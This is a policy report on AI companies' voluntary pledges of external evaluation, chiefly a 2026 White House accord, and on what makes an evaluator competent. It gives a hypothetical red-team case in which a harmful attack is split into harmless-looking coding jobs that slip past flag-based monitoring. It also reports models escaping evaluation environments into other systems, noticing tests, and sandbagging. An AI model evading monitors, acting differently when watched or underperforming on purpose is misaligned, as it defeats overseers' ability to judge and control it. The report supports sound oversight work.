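# External evaluation promises in voluntary AI company pledges and how to hold companies to them

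## What external evaluation pledges are and where they came from

An external evaluation pledge is an artificial intelligence (AI) company's public promise to let outsiders test its models or check its safety practices. Large AI developers have made such promises since 2023. The most recent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a one-page document that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each promised, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

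On 3 December, after officials met with the six companies, the White House added a deadline, announcing that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (CNA, 2026). As of 4 December, they have 27 days left. A legal commentary in the National Law Review found that the Accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and the terms CNA reported in December add none. The companies could therefore hire a large accounting firm, a university laboratory or a consultancy that has never tested an AI model.

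People in the audit trade noticed the gap quickly. Desai (2026), the head of the assessment firm Schellman, wrote an article headlined "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, and a working auditor called for rules on the profession in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Both writers have a commercial interest in the answer, since Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and the other writer works as an auditor. Their interest is a reason to treat the rules they propose with care, but only a weak reason to doubt the gap, which anyone can confirm by reading one page.

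### Why anyone wants an outsider

The developer of a model knows more about it than anyone else. The developer's staff have the training records, the earlier versions, the internal test results and months of experience with how the model behaves. But the developer also gains from a favourable evaluation, because a bad one can delay a release that it has spent heavily to prepare. Kumari writes in *US AI accord* that the company is both the creator of the technology and its primary assessor.

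The developer knows the most about its system and has much to gain from what it says, so the public has reason to doubt its statements and no means to verify them. The public could simply ask the developer if it had nothing to gain, or check its claims if the relevant facts were open to everyone. Company accounts pose the same problem, since managers know the books best and benefit from good figures. The National Law Review drew the comparison with financial institutions and public companies, where outside auditors are routine. The principle is that management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work.

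Two objections to external evaluation are fair. An outsider starts out knowing less than the insiders, may miss what they already know, and can then give false comfort because it looks independent. And a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator may get one that shares its interest in favorable results. The National Law Review accepted that an auditor chosen by the company can still do a meaningful review if there are safeguards for its independence and the audit's scope is wide enough.

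AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quoted a more sweeping objection from Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. He thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers can reduce the risks. He may be right that evaluation is insufficient. But even if liability and regulation replaced voluntary promises, courts and regulators would face the same shortage of knowledge and would still need competent outsiders to examine the model and report honestly on it.

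### What the different checks examine

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company that no law required it to make, though other laws may apply to the promise once it is made. A third-party evaluator is a person or organisation outside the company, and not controlled by it, that examines its models or safety practices. This definition excludes a company's own testing team but can include a paid contractor, though the payment raises questions about independence.

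Announcements tend to run together several activities that such an evaluator might carry out. An invented release shows how far apart they are.

Suppose a company called Northlight is about to release Heron, a model that writes and runs computer code. Northlight has a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The framework says that if Heron completes more than 20 of 100 simulated computer break-ins, Northlight will offer it only to vetted customers. Northlight also has a monitoring system that flags suspicious use, and an employee is supposed to review every flag within an hour. The company has promised to publish a system card, the report on a model's tests and safeguards, on the day of release.

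A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. In this example, the evaluator builds an isolated network, has Heron attempt the 100 break-ins and counts 14 successes, which is under the threshold. That result applies to the version tested, with the tools and time Heron had. A patient attacker with better tools might get 30 successes from the same model. The evaluation also doesn't cover the monitoring system.

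Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people acting as adversaries. Many writers count it as one kind of model evaluation, though a red team looks for a weakness rather than measuring a rate as the test above does. Northlight's outside red team spends two weeks trying to get Heron to assist with an attack that it normally refuses to help with. On the ninth day, somebody splits the attack into a dozen coding jobs that each look harmless, and Heron does all of them. One success like this proves that the weakness exists. Two weeks without a success would have proved much less, since the next team might still have thought of the trick. The exercise also doesn't estimate how many real users would find the weakness.

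In an audit, the evaluator checks whether a company's controls and practices meet stated criteria. Northlight's auditor takes 200 flags from a trial period and finds that staff reviewed 188 of them within the hour. Northlight learns about 12 late reviews, which is useful. But the criterion concerns flags, and the split-up attack raises none because no single piece of it looks suspicious. The monitoring system could pass with all 200 flags reviewed on time and still miss the one attack that the red team knows works.

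A compliance review is narrower still. The reviewer checks only whether the company did what a particular rule or promise required. Northlight passes because it ran the 100 tests before the release, applied the threshold of 20 as written, and published the system card on the right day. The reviewer does not assess whether 20 was a sensible threshold or whether the break-ins resembled real ones.

Northlight could now truthfully announce that independent experts had tested, audited and reviewed Heron, even though an attacker could still use it. So the first thing to find out about any claim of outside evaluation is which of these activities took place. The Accord's external commitment concerns whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, which is closest to an audit. In the December announcement, the auditor monitors "model safety", which could be a different job.

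### From accountability to a chain of six links

An outside check does not by itself make a company answerable to anyone. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning any person or body to which the actor owes an account, such as a parliament, a court or a board of directors. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge what it hears, and the actor may face consequences.

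The definition suits voluntary pledges in two ways. Bovens allowed the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, so a promise that no law required can still create an accountable relationship. He also counted informal consequences, such as bad publicity, alongside formal penalties. A company that publishes a long system card is being transparent, but under this definition it is accountable only if somebody can question its explanation and reach a judgement, and that judgement can have consequences.

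Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, needs a step that the definition leaves implicit. A parliamentary committee can summon a minister and learn a good deal by asking questions, but it would hardly know what to ask about Heron and could not check the answers. It needs an evaluator to look on its behalf, and the evaluator can report only on what the company lets it see. The process therefore has six links: promise, evaluator, access, finding, response and consequence.

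| Link | Why the chain needs it | How it could fail at Northlight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise | The forum needs a standard to compare conduct with. | Northlight promises "outside input" on Heron, which a single phone call would satisfy. |
| Evaluator | The forum cannot examine the model itself. | Northlight hires a firm that knows office security and has never tested a model. |
| Access | The evaluator can judge only what it sees. | The red team gets an early version of Heron, and Northlight releases a later one. |
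| Finding | The forum needs a conclusion that it can read and question. | The auditor reports the 12 late reviews to managers, and nobody else learns of them. |
| Response | The company has to explain itself and correct the problem. | Northlight thanks the red team and releases Heron without a fix. |
| Consequence | The company needs a reason to respond next time. | A newspaper reports the missing fix, and no customer, director or official acts on it. |

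A strong link cannot make up for a missing one. An excellent evaluator with poor access produces a poor finding, and an excellent finding changes nothing if managers may ignore it. "Accountability gap" here means any such missing link. Gaps near the start of the chain are harder to spot than gaps near the end. When a company ignores a damning report, the report still exists, but when an evaluator was incompetent or saw too little, the result is usually a clean one that outsiders cannot distinguish from the result of a thorough examination that found no problems.

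It also matters which forum receives the account. Under the Accord, the external auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's own board, and the National Law Review found no requirement to publish the reports. Independent directors can be a serious forum, with real power over managers, but customers, officials and the public may learn only what the company chooses to announce about the reports.

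### The pledges so far

Five pledges, or pairs of pledges, make up the main line.

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed voluntary commitments with the Biden White House, including tests by outside experts before release. Further companies, Nvidia among them, joined that September.
- October 2023: The G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which companies may adopt voluntarily and which includes independent external testing.
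- May 2024: Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risk.
- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this.
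- 29 September 2026: President Trump and the executives of six companies signed the Accord.

Signatories vary between pledges. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the company pledges of 2023, 2024 and September 2026. Microsoft joined the first two, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting in September without signing the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord's commitments on auditors therefore don't apply to Microsoft, though its earlier promises still stand.

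Little of the Accord was new to the companies. AP noted that they had already begun or promised some of the steps, and Anthropic and OpenAI had made a similar promise of an outside evaluator just seventeen days earlier. The government's position changed more. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had been suspicious of the groups best suited to such reviews. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. The change came weeks before congressional elections. Eastland reported it in the context of a series of hacks by OpenAI's agents, warnings from former AI company employees, and a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who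 back stricter AI guardrails.

The administration endorsed outside auditors but did not take charge of them. In June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before release, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treated the Accord as a move away from that and towards self-policing by companies. On the day of the signing, Trump called the document "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). In the same report, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said that the leaders at the meeting had drafted the list of principles, which would mean that the companies helped write the promise they have to keep.

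## How to read the text of a pledge

If the company leaders drafted the Accord's principles, as Zuckerberg said, they chose the words knowing that their own companies would have to follow them. Anyone judging the text has to separate what it requires of a company from what it only suggests. A reader can do most of this by asking seven questions, which apply to any clause about outside evaluation.

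1. Who evaluates? "Independent experts" could mean a national laboratory or a consultant with a free afternoon. A useful clause names the evaluator, or at least the qualifications and independence it needs.
2. What does the evaluator examine? It could be the model, the safeguards around the model, or the company's obedience to its own policy.
3. When? An evaluation before release can delay the release. An annual audit might come eleven months after it.
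4. With what access? An evaluator with an ordinary customer account sees far less than one who can read internal test results and question staff.
5. Who may publish? If only the company may, the public will mostly hear about findings that the company likes.
6. Who must act on the findings? Somebody inside the company needs a duty to fix the problem, preferably by a date.
7. Who can sanction a breach? It might be a regulator, a court or a large customer, and the sanction needn't be a fine.

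A quick way to apply them is to work out the least a company could do and still truthfully claim to have kept its promise. Suppose Northlight promises to "seek external input as appropriate" before it releases Heron. Because Northlight decides what is appropriate, it could seek no input and still keep the promise. If Northlight had promised that a particular laboratory would test the release version before launch, an outsider could find out whether that happened.

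Some words are reason for suspicion in any pledge. "Robust" and "independent" set no standard until someone defines them. "Aim to" means that a company can miss the target without breaking its word. "Issues are remediated" leaves out who must remediate them. Loose wording doesn't prove bad faith, since people also write loosely when they are in a hurry or haven't agreed on the details.

### The Accord, phrase by phrase

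The Accord is about 300 words long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) together quote nearly all of its operative wording. Their quotations differ by one pronoun, so anyone holding a company to the exact words should use the copy the White House posted. Its core is a list of four "layers of controls and audits".

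Under the first item on the list, each company is to "implement robust internal controls" that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models "during training and deployment". (Alignment means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer wants.) A company that only records how much better a model is getting at computer break-ins has still monitored it. The clause doesn't require the company to set a threshold, or to stop when the model reaches one. The controls have to cover "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so a company may add other risks but doesn't have to.

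The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This wording states the purpose of the controls and doesn't guarantee the result. A company whose model breaks into a stranger's server could argue that it had controls meant to prevent this, and that they failed. The clause is stronger on timing, because the words "during training and deployment" attach to the monitoring, so the part about hacking arguably applies at all times, including during tests. Including tests matters because Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from evaluation environments, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted.

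An internal team then checks that "all of the controls, monitoring, and detection" work as intended and that "any issues are remediated". "All" and "any" are the most demanding words in the document. But the company picks the team, and no rule requires its members to be separate from the staff who built the controls.

Under the Accord, the company is also to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company needs only one such partner and can choose either an auditor or an evaluator, although these are different jobs. The Accord doesn't define "independent", so the wording doesn't clearly exclude a competitor. Musk said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* The Accord doesn't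 include an arrangement for companies to evaluate each other, but a company that tried this could claim that its rival was both external and independent.

The most important words in the clause are "as intended", because the company decides what is intended. Northlight wants its staff to review every flag within an hour, and its auditor found 12 late reviews out of 200. If Northlight had extended the target to one day before the audit began, all 200 reviews might have passed, though its monitoring would have been no better. An auditor working under this clause checks only whether controls meet the company's own standard, so the auditor can find that every control operates as intended even when the model is far too dangerous to release.

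A more generous reading is that the external clause covers at least some model evaluation, because the controls are supposed to include monitoring a model's capabilities. If Northlight's monitoring finds that Heron succeeded in 14 of 100 break-in attempts, the obvious way to check the monitoring is to repeat the attempts and compare the results. I think the wording permits this reading, but a company that wanted only a review of its paperwork could also defend that choice. Kumari pointed out that the Accord has no single testing method that would settle the matter.

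Finally, the independent board committee that receives the reports has to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". This is the Accord's best answer to any of the seven questions, because it gives a duty to a body with power over managers. But the Accord doesn't prescribe how the committee should operate or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, as the National Law Review observed. The duty also covers only issues that somebody has identified.

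So to meet the pledge's wording on outside evaluation, a signatory need only hire one firm, on terms the company chooses, to compare the company's controls with the company's own targets and report privately to a few directors. A signatory could also do much more under the same wording.

### "Should" and "are committed"

Commentators disagree about whether the signatories promised anything. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the Accord, reported that the document uses "should" throughout. The four layers actually open with bare verbs, without "should": implement, empower, partner, designate. But Infosecurity Magazine wrote in its summary that companies that train and deploy frontier models "should establish" the four layers, which suggests that one "should" before the list applies to all of them. If so, AI Central is right about the effect, and the list by itself is a recommendation.

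At the end of the document, however, the signatories wrote that implementing "these controls and audits" is critical, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "This" can only refer to implementing the controls and audits, so the list is most naturally read as both advice to the whole industry and a promise by the six companies that signed. They also wrote that they hold this view "regardless of whether this is required of companies", so a signatory can't fairly claim to be waiting for a law.

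Press reports describe the same page differently. Singh (2026), in the Reuters report *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, used "asked" and "urged", while Free Press Journal used "mandates". "Mandates" is too strong because no one can compel a company to comply with the document. "Urged" is too weak for the six signatories because it doesn't reflect the document's last lines. A reader who relied on either report would misjudge what a signatory owes.

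### The milestones of 3 December

The original Accord had no dates. After the meeting on 3 December, the White House announced four milestones. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them.

| What the companies agreed to do | By when | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" | 31 December 2026 | Who the auditor is, what qualifies it, and when it must first report |
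| Announce a process for implementing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | When the controls have to work |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | What the minimum is, and whether all six companies share it |
| "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | What follows if the committee finds a breach, or doesn't meet |

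The milestones set a deadline for hiring the auditor but none for an assessment. A company could sign a contract on New Year's Eve, release several models before receiving its first report in 2028, and still meet the deadline.

The order of the dates is also odd. The companies hire their auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for the controls aren't due until a month later. For that first month, the auditor may have no criteria beyond whatever the company already had. The auditor might use the time to help write the standards, which would make them better but would leave it checking its own work later. Similarly, if the board committee meets in January, it will probably review the company's compliance before the auditor has any findings.

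Some of the wording also changed. In the December text, the companies "hire" an auditor, which is firmer than their earlier promise to "partner" with an auditor or evaluator. However, its description of the controls mentions alignment but not capabilities, and it covers access to systems in "unexpected" ways rather than "unintended" ones. A company that knows its model tends to get into other people's networks might claim to have expected it. I wouldn't give these differences much weight, because the December text is a government press statement summarising a meeting, and the six companies haven't signed it as an amendment. Still, the differences show why a company should put its own version in writing.

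The milestones do not specify who the auditor is, what qualifications it must have, whether it has a right to publish, or what the sanction is for a breach. Only a committee of the company's own board reviews compliance.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The earlier pledges are longer than the Accord and in some places more exact. In the commitments that the Biden White House brokered in July 2023, the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" of their models and said they would use independent experts for major public releases. They also listed what the red teams should examine, including biological and chemical risks, cyber capabilities and whether a model could copy itself. This red-teaming tests the model itself, whereas the Accord's external clause covers the controls around the model.

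The White House said in its fact sheet that testing would happen before release, but in the commitments themselves, the companies attached red-teaming to "major public releases" without stating that it had to come first. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, so a second-place developer could release a model weaker than the leader's without being bound by them. Fortune (2023) reported that the commitments also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

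The preamble to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in the September version for companies that joined later, covers how long the promises last. The signatories intended them to remain in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, so they didn't lapse when a new president took office. The drafters left open whether a state or European law would end them. They also wrote that the management of each commitment is "specific to the capabilities of each AI system", which gives a company some room to do less for a model it considers weak. ETO's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the private sector rather than the government as the source of the earlier July document. That seems right, because the companies have to carry out the commitments.

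The Hiroshima code of October 2023 gives more detail on timing. The G7 governments recommended "independent external testing" at several points in a system's life, in particular before deployment. They also recommended mitigating the risks that the tests identify and publishing reports with the results. But nearly every sentence uses "should", and organisations attend to the listed risks "as appropriate". A company that adopts the code can therefore claim to have accepted advice rather than a duty. A reader should look at what the company itself wrote when it signed up.

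In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, signatories promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. Because of the qualifier "if at all", a company could keep this promise by publishing one sentence stating that it involves nobody. The signatories also agreed that their risk assessments should consider results from external evaluations "as appropriate".

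The clause still puts some pressure on companies. If a company has to publish "we involve nobody", journalists, customers and legislators can question it, so it may prefer to hire an evaluator. The clause also covers adherence, so a company must disclose if it lets no outsider check whether it follows its own policy.

The Seoul text also shows why press summaries are a poor substitute for the pledge itself. A report carried on Nordot said that "trusted actors", possibly including governments, would define the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. The commitments leave that decision to the companies, with input from such actors. The report was right that the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. That is a stronger response than any in the Accord, but the company's own assessment triggers it, and an outside evaluator's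 finding does not have to.

### The government testing framework of June 2026

Between Seoul and the Accord, the US government set up its own voluntary pre-release scheme. President Trump established it on 2 June 2026 in an order on Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security. Much of the order concerned the defence of government computer systems, according to the summary in ETO's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026). Crowell & Moring described the pre-release scheme as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models.

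On paper, this answers two of the seven questions better than the Accord does, because the government is the evaluator and the examination comes before release. The rest is harder to assess. On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the government then kept its rulebook private.

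A private rulebook can still bind the companies that have read it, and officials can check their conduct against it, but outsiders can't. If Northlight announced that Heron had passed the government's tests, a customer would not know what the tests covered, whether Northlight could have released Heron even if it had failed, or whether Northlight had agreed to all or only part of the framework. A smaller developer that hasn't seen the rulebook may also have to compete with companies that know what the government expects.

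There is a decent argument for keeping test items secret, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train a model to pass. But officials could publish the rest of a framework, including who does the testing, at what stage, and what happens after a failure, without revealing them. Anyone who needs to rely on a company's claim to have passed should ask the company or the White House for the framework, in case either has released it since August.

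### Scoring the four public pledges

This report assigned the scores below to compare the wording of the pledges, not the companies' conduct. For each question, a pledge scores 0 if it gives no answer, 1 if its answer is partial, optional or only a recommendation, and 2 if it makes clear who must do what. On publication, a pledge scores 1 if the company promises to report, and would score 2 only if it gave the evaluator the right to publish. The Accord's column includes the December milestones, without which it would score 0 for timing.

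| Question | White House 2023 | Hiroshima 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who evaluates? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What does the evaluator examine? | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| When? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With what access? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Who may publish? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Who must act on findings? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Who can sanction a breach? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

I gave the Accord 2 for action on findings because the question is who must act, and the Accord requires an independent committee of directors to ensure that the company fixes the problems. None of the earlier pledges gives any particular body that job for an outside evaluator's findings. A sceptic would give the Accord 1, because the committee has no deadline, no instructions for serious cases and no obligation to tell anyone what it did. How well the committee does its job is part of the company's record,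 which this score does not measure.

Seoul's 1 for who evaluates could reasonably be 0, since "if at all" allows a company to use no evaluator. The signatories did list the kinds of outsider they had in mind, including independent third-party evaluators and governments, and they owe the public an explanation of what part these play. That is a partial answer. Someone who thinks that an optional evaluator is no evaluator should change the score to 0, and nothing else in the table would move. (Seoul's 1 for access is generous as well. It rests on a line about sharing details that are too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, "as appropriate".)

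The rows are more informative than the column totals, which are 5, 5, 6 and 5 out of 14 and make the pledges look interchangeable. In three years, none of these pledges has included a sanction, named an evaluator or defined an evaluator's qualifications. The Accord does better than its predecessors on who must act and worse on publication.

The Accord's lack of a public reporting promise matters less than it seems, because all six signatories had already promised to report publicly in some form on their safety work. xAI did so in Seoul, and the other five did so in the 2023 commitments. Signing the Accord doesn't release them from those promises, so an official or customer who wants a published result can cite the older text.

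### The case for loose wording

There is a reasonable case for not prescribing a specific test in a pledge. Testing methods change quickly, and a pledge that required the best test of 2023 would look outdated by now. The National Law Review argued similarly about regulation, saying that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may age considerably better than a rule on how to build a model. To allow for such changes, the Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they explain the change in public.

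Evaluators are also scarce. If the Accord had required an auditor with years of experience testing frontier models, only a handful of organisations might have qualified, and six companies would have been competing for them by the end of December. That could have caused a bottleneck, or a rush to label new firms as qualified.

The hardest constraint was probably getting six competitors to sign one page when any of them could refuse. AI Central criticizes the Accord for requiring less than any signatory had publicly demanded that month. But this could happen even if every company was sincere. One company may want embedded evaluators and another may want federal regulation, and a text that both will sign contains only what they agree on. AI Central argues instead that the four layers match what the big developers already have, so they gain credit for compliance now and an advantage over smaller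 rivals if Congress later turns the text into law. Both explanations fit the wording, and I don't see how we could tell from the wording alone which is right.

The defence works better for some of the seven questions than for others. Changing test methods are a good reason not to specify which tests an evaluator runs, and a shortage of evaluators is a good reason to be flexible about qualifications for a year or two. Neither is a reason to leave out when the first report is due, who may read it, or who decides whether the company has broken its promise, because those answers don't depend on which tests are used. The need for agreement might explain why they are missing from the joint text, but it doesn't stop any one company from supplying them. Each of the six could publish its auditor's name and terms of engagement on the day it signs the contract, without the agreement of the other five.

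## Who counts as a competent evaluator

Publishing an auditor's name helps only if people can judge whether the auditor is competent. The Accord lets a company hire a single "auditor or evaluator" for a role that requires both testing frontier models and auditing controls, skills that people usually learn in different careers.

### Testing a model

A tester has to find out the most a model can do, which may be far more than it does on the first attempt. This is called capability elicitation, and it means giving the model the tools, time, instructions and sometimes extra training that a determined user would give it.

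An experienced tester reads the records of failed attempts before believing a low score, because a model can fail when the test doesn't give it a proper chance, even if it can do the task. Heron succeeded in 14 of 100 simulated break-ins, which kept it under Northlight's threshold of 20. If the test software had crashed during 36 of the 86 failures, Heron would have succeeded in 14 of the 64 break-ins it got to attempt, or about 22%. At that rate, 100 working attempts would have put it over the threshold.

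Chance causes a similar problem. As Fathom wrote in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the same input can produce different outputs, so running a test once doesn't verify a system. If Heron has a 5% chance of completing a particular break-in, a tester who tries once will miss the danger 95% of the time. With 60 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%, and a real attacker can easily try 60 times.

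Models also sometimes notice that they are being tested. In October 2025, LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, a Greek news report, described Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 telling its evaluators that it thought they were testing it. Anthropic found signs that the model had noticed something artificial in about 13% of automated scenarios. A model that suspects a test tends to follow its rules more strictly, so the results can be too favourable. In a related problem called sandbagging, a model deliberately performs worse than it can. A tester has to look for both, for instance by making scenarios resemble ordinary use and comparing runs where the model voices suspicion with the rest.

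### Auditing a company's controls

An auditor's main skill is deciding what evidence would support a conclusion and then getting it. Northlight's auditor found 12 late reviews in a sample of 200 flags, or 6%. If the auditor drew the sample at random, the true share of late reviews is probably between 3% and 10%. But if Northlight's staff picked the 200 flags, the auditor can conclude little about the rest. The staff might have picked only flags from weekday office hours, when the monitoring team is at full strength. A trained auditor would ask for the complete list of flags, compare it with the system's logs to see whether any are missing, and choose the sample without Northlight's help.

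Auditors also have to define the scope of an audit, so that nobody mistakes a check of the monitoring system for a check of the whole company. In a well-run firm, a senior colleague who did not work on the audit reviews the evidence before the report goes out.

A firm with only auditing skills would probably accept Heron's 86 failures because they are recorded as failures. It would also miss the red team's split-up attack, which raises no flags. A firm with only testing skills might catch both problems but accept the 200 flags that Northlight handed over. It might also fail to check whether Northlight changed Heron between the test and the release, because that requires checking records carefully.

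Work by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) shows the value of testing skill. According to a list of posts by METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone who only read the systems' documentation would probably have missed these vulnerabilities.

Technical knowledge also helps with judging a company's written arguments. Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That doesn't mean the risk is high. But a compliance reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had published a risk report would have missed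 the weakness in its argument.

One firm doesn't need both skills. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* describes an international assurance standard, ISAE 3000, under which a practitioner gives the formal conclusion and someone else, who may be a technical expert, measures the subject against the criteria. BABL AI sells audits, so it has an interest in presenting the existing framework as suitable. Still, dividing the work this way is sensible if somebody takes responsibility for the whole. Otherwise the tester and the auditor may each assume that the other compared the model versions.

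### Four existing answers

Several documents already set out who should qualify as an evaluator. The table compares two documents written for evaluators of frontier models with two new California laws on AI auditors.

| Criterion | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's requirements | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill in testing models | Significant expertise in the risk, and experience of model evaluations | Deep expertise, including how an evaluation can go wrong | The team together has the skills the audit needs | Staff with sufficient technical expertise |
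| Skill in auditing controls | No specific requirement | Not one of the four requirements | Auditors follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist | The state considers existing audit standards when it writes its criteria |
| Who decides first whether an evaluator qualifies | The developer | Anthropic | The auditor itself | A state agency |
| When it applies | Published in July 2025 | Announced in October 2026 | From 2029 | Criteria due by 2028 |

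#### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) has the most detailed criteria for evaluators. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is backed by fines. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. These evaluators must have significant expertise in the particular risk, along with technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have information security procedures and agree to protect confidential information.

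The Code's examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation teams in general include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published and well-regarded evaluation method, or three years of work in a directly relevant field. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, included academic or professional expertise in its summary of what external evaluators need. On any reading, this bar is higher than the Accord's and would exclude a consultancy that had never tested a model.

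One of two exemptions lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model the developer understands well. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference that would materially raise the risk. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship usually won't, because developers release flagships to improve on earlier scores.

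The other exemption applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It can then go ahead without one, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption doesn't specify how much allowance to make, so Northlight could decide that a score of 14 with no outside check is too close to 20 and restrict Heron, or it could write that it had considered the uncertainty and release Heron anyway.

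During the drafting of the Code, the European think tank interface asked for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search. The final text mentions a four-week search only as an example. interface also wanted a clear accreditation scheme, but the Code's clause on evaluators lacks one. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still collecting advice on what qualifications to require, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for a workshop planned for July. Developers therefore had to decide for themselves what "adequately qualified" meant in borderline cases for almost a year after the Code was published.

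#### Anthropic's requirements and AEF-1

Anthropic announced its own requirements for evaluators on 15 October 2026. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists four: deep expertise, real independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. The expertise must include understanding how an evaluation can fail, for example because a model pretends to share its developer's aims. This is a better test of competence than a degree, because it concerns the mistake most likely to make an evaluation miss a real problem.

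Anthropic also divides the work by subject. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees work inside the company, while SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry body, gave extra expertise as one reason to bring in third parties. The weakness of Anthropic's list is that the company applies it itself and could relax a requirement next year without any outside body's approval.

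The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that mainly sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Those conditions protect a good evaluator from a difficult client, but meeting them doesn't prove that an evaluator can elicit a model's full cyber capabilities. A company that cites AEF-1 should also explain why its evaluator has the right skills.

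#### The two California laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Both bills changed a good deal before enactment, so anyone citing them should use the signed texts.

Under the signed version of AB 1405, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. To register, auditors describe themselves in up to 500 words, list any certifications they hold and submit a standard operating procedure. There is no exam, and the registry must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse the listed auditors.

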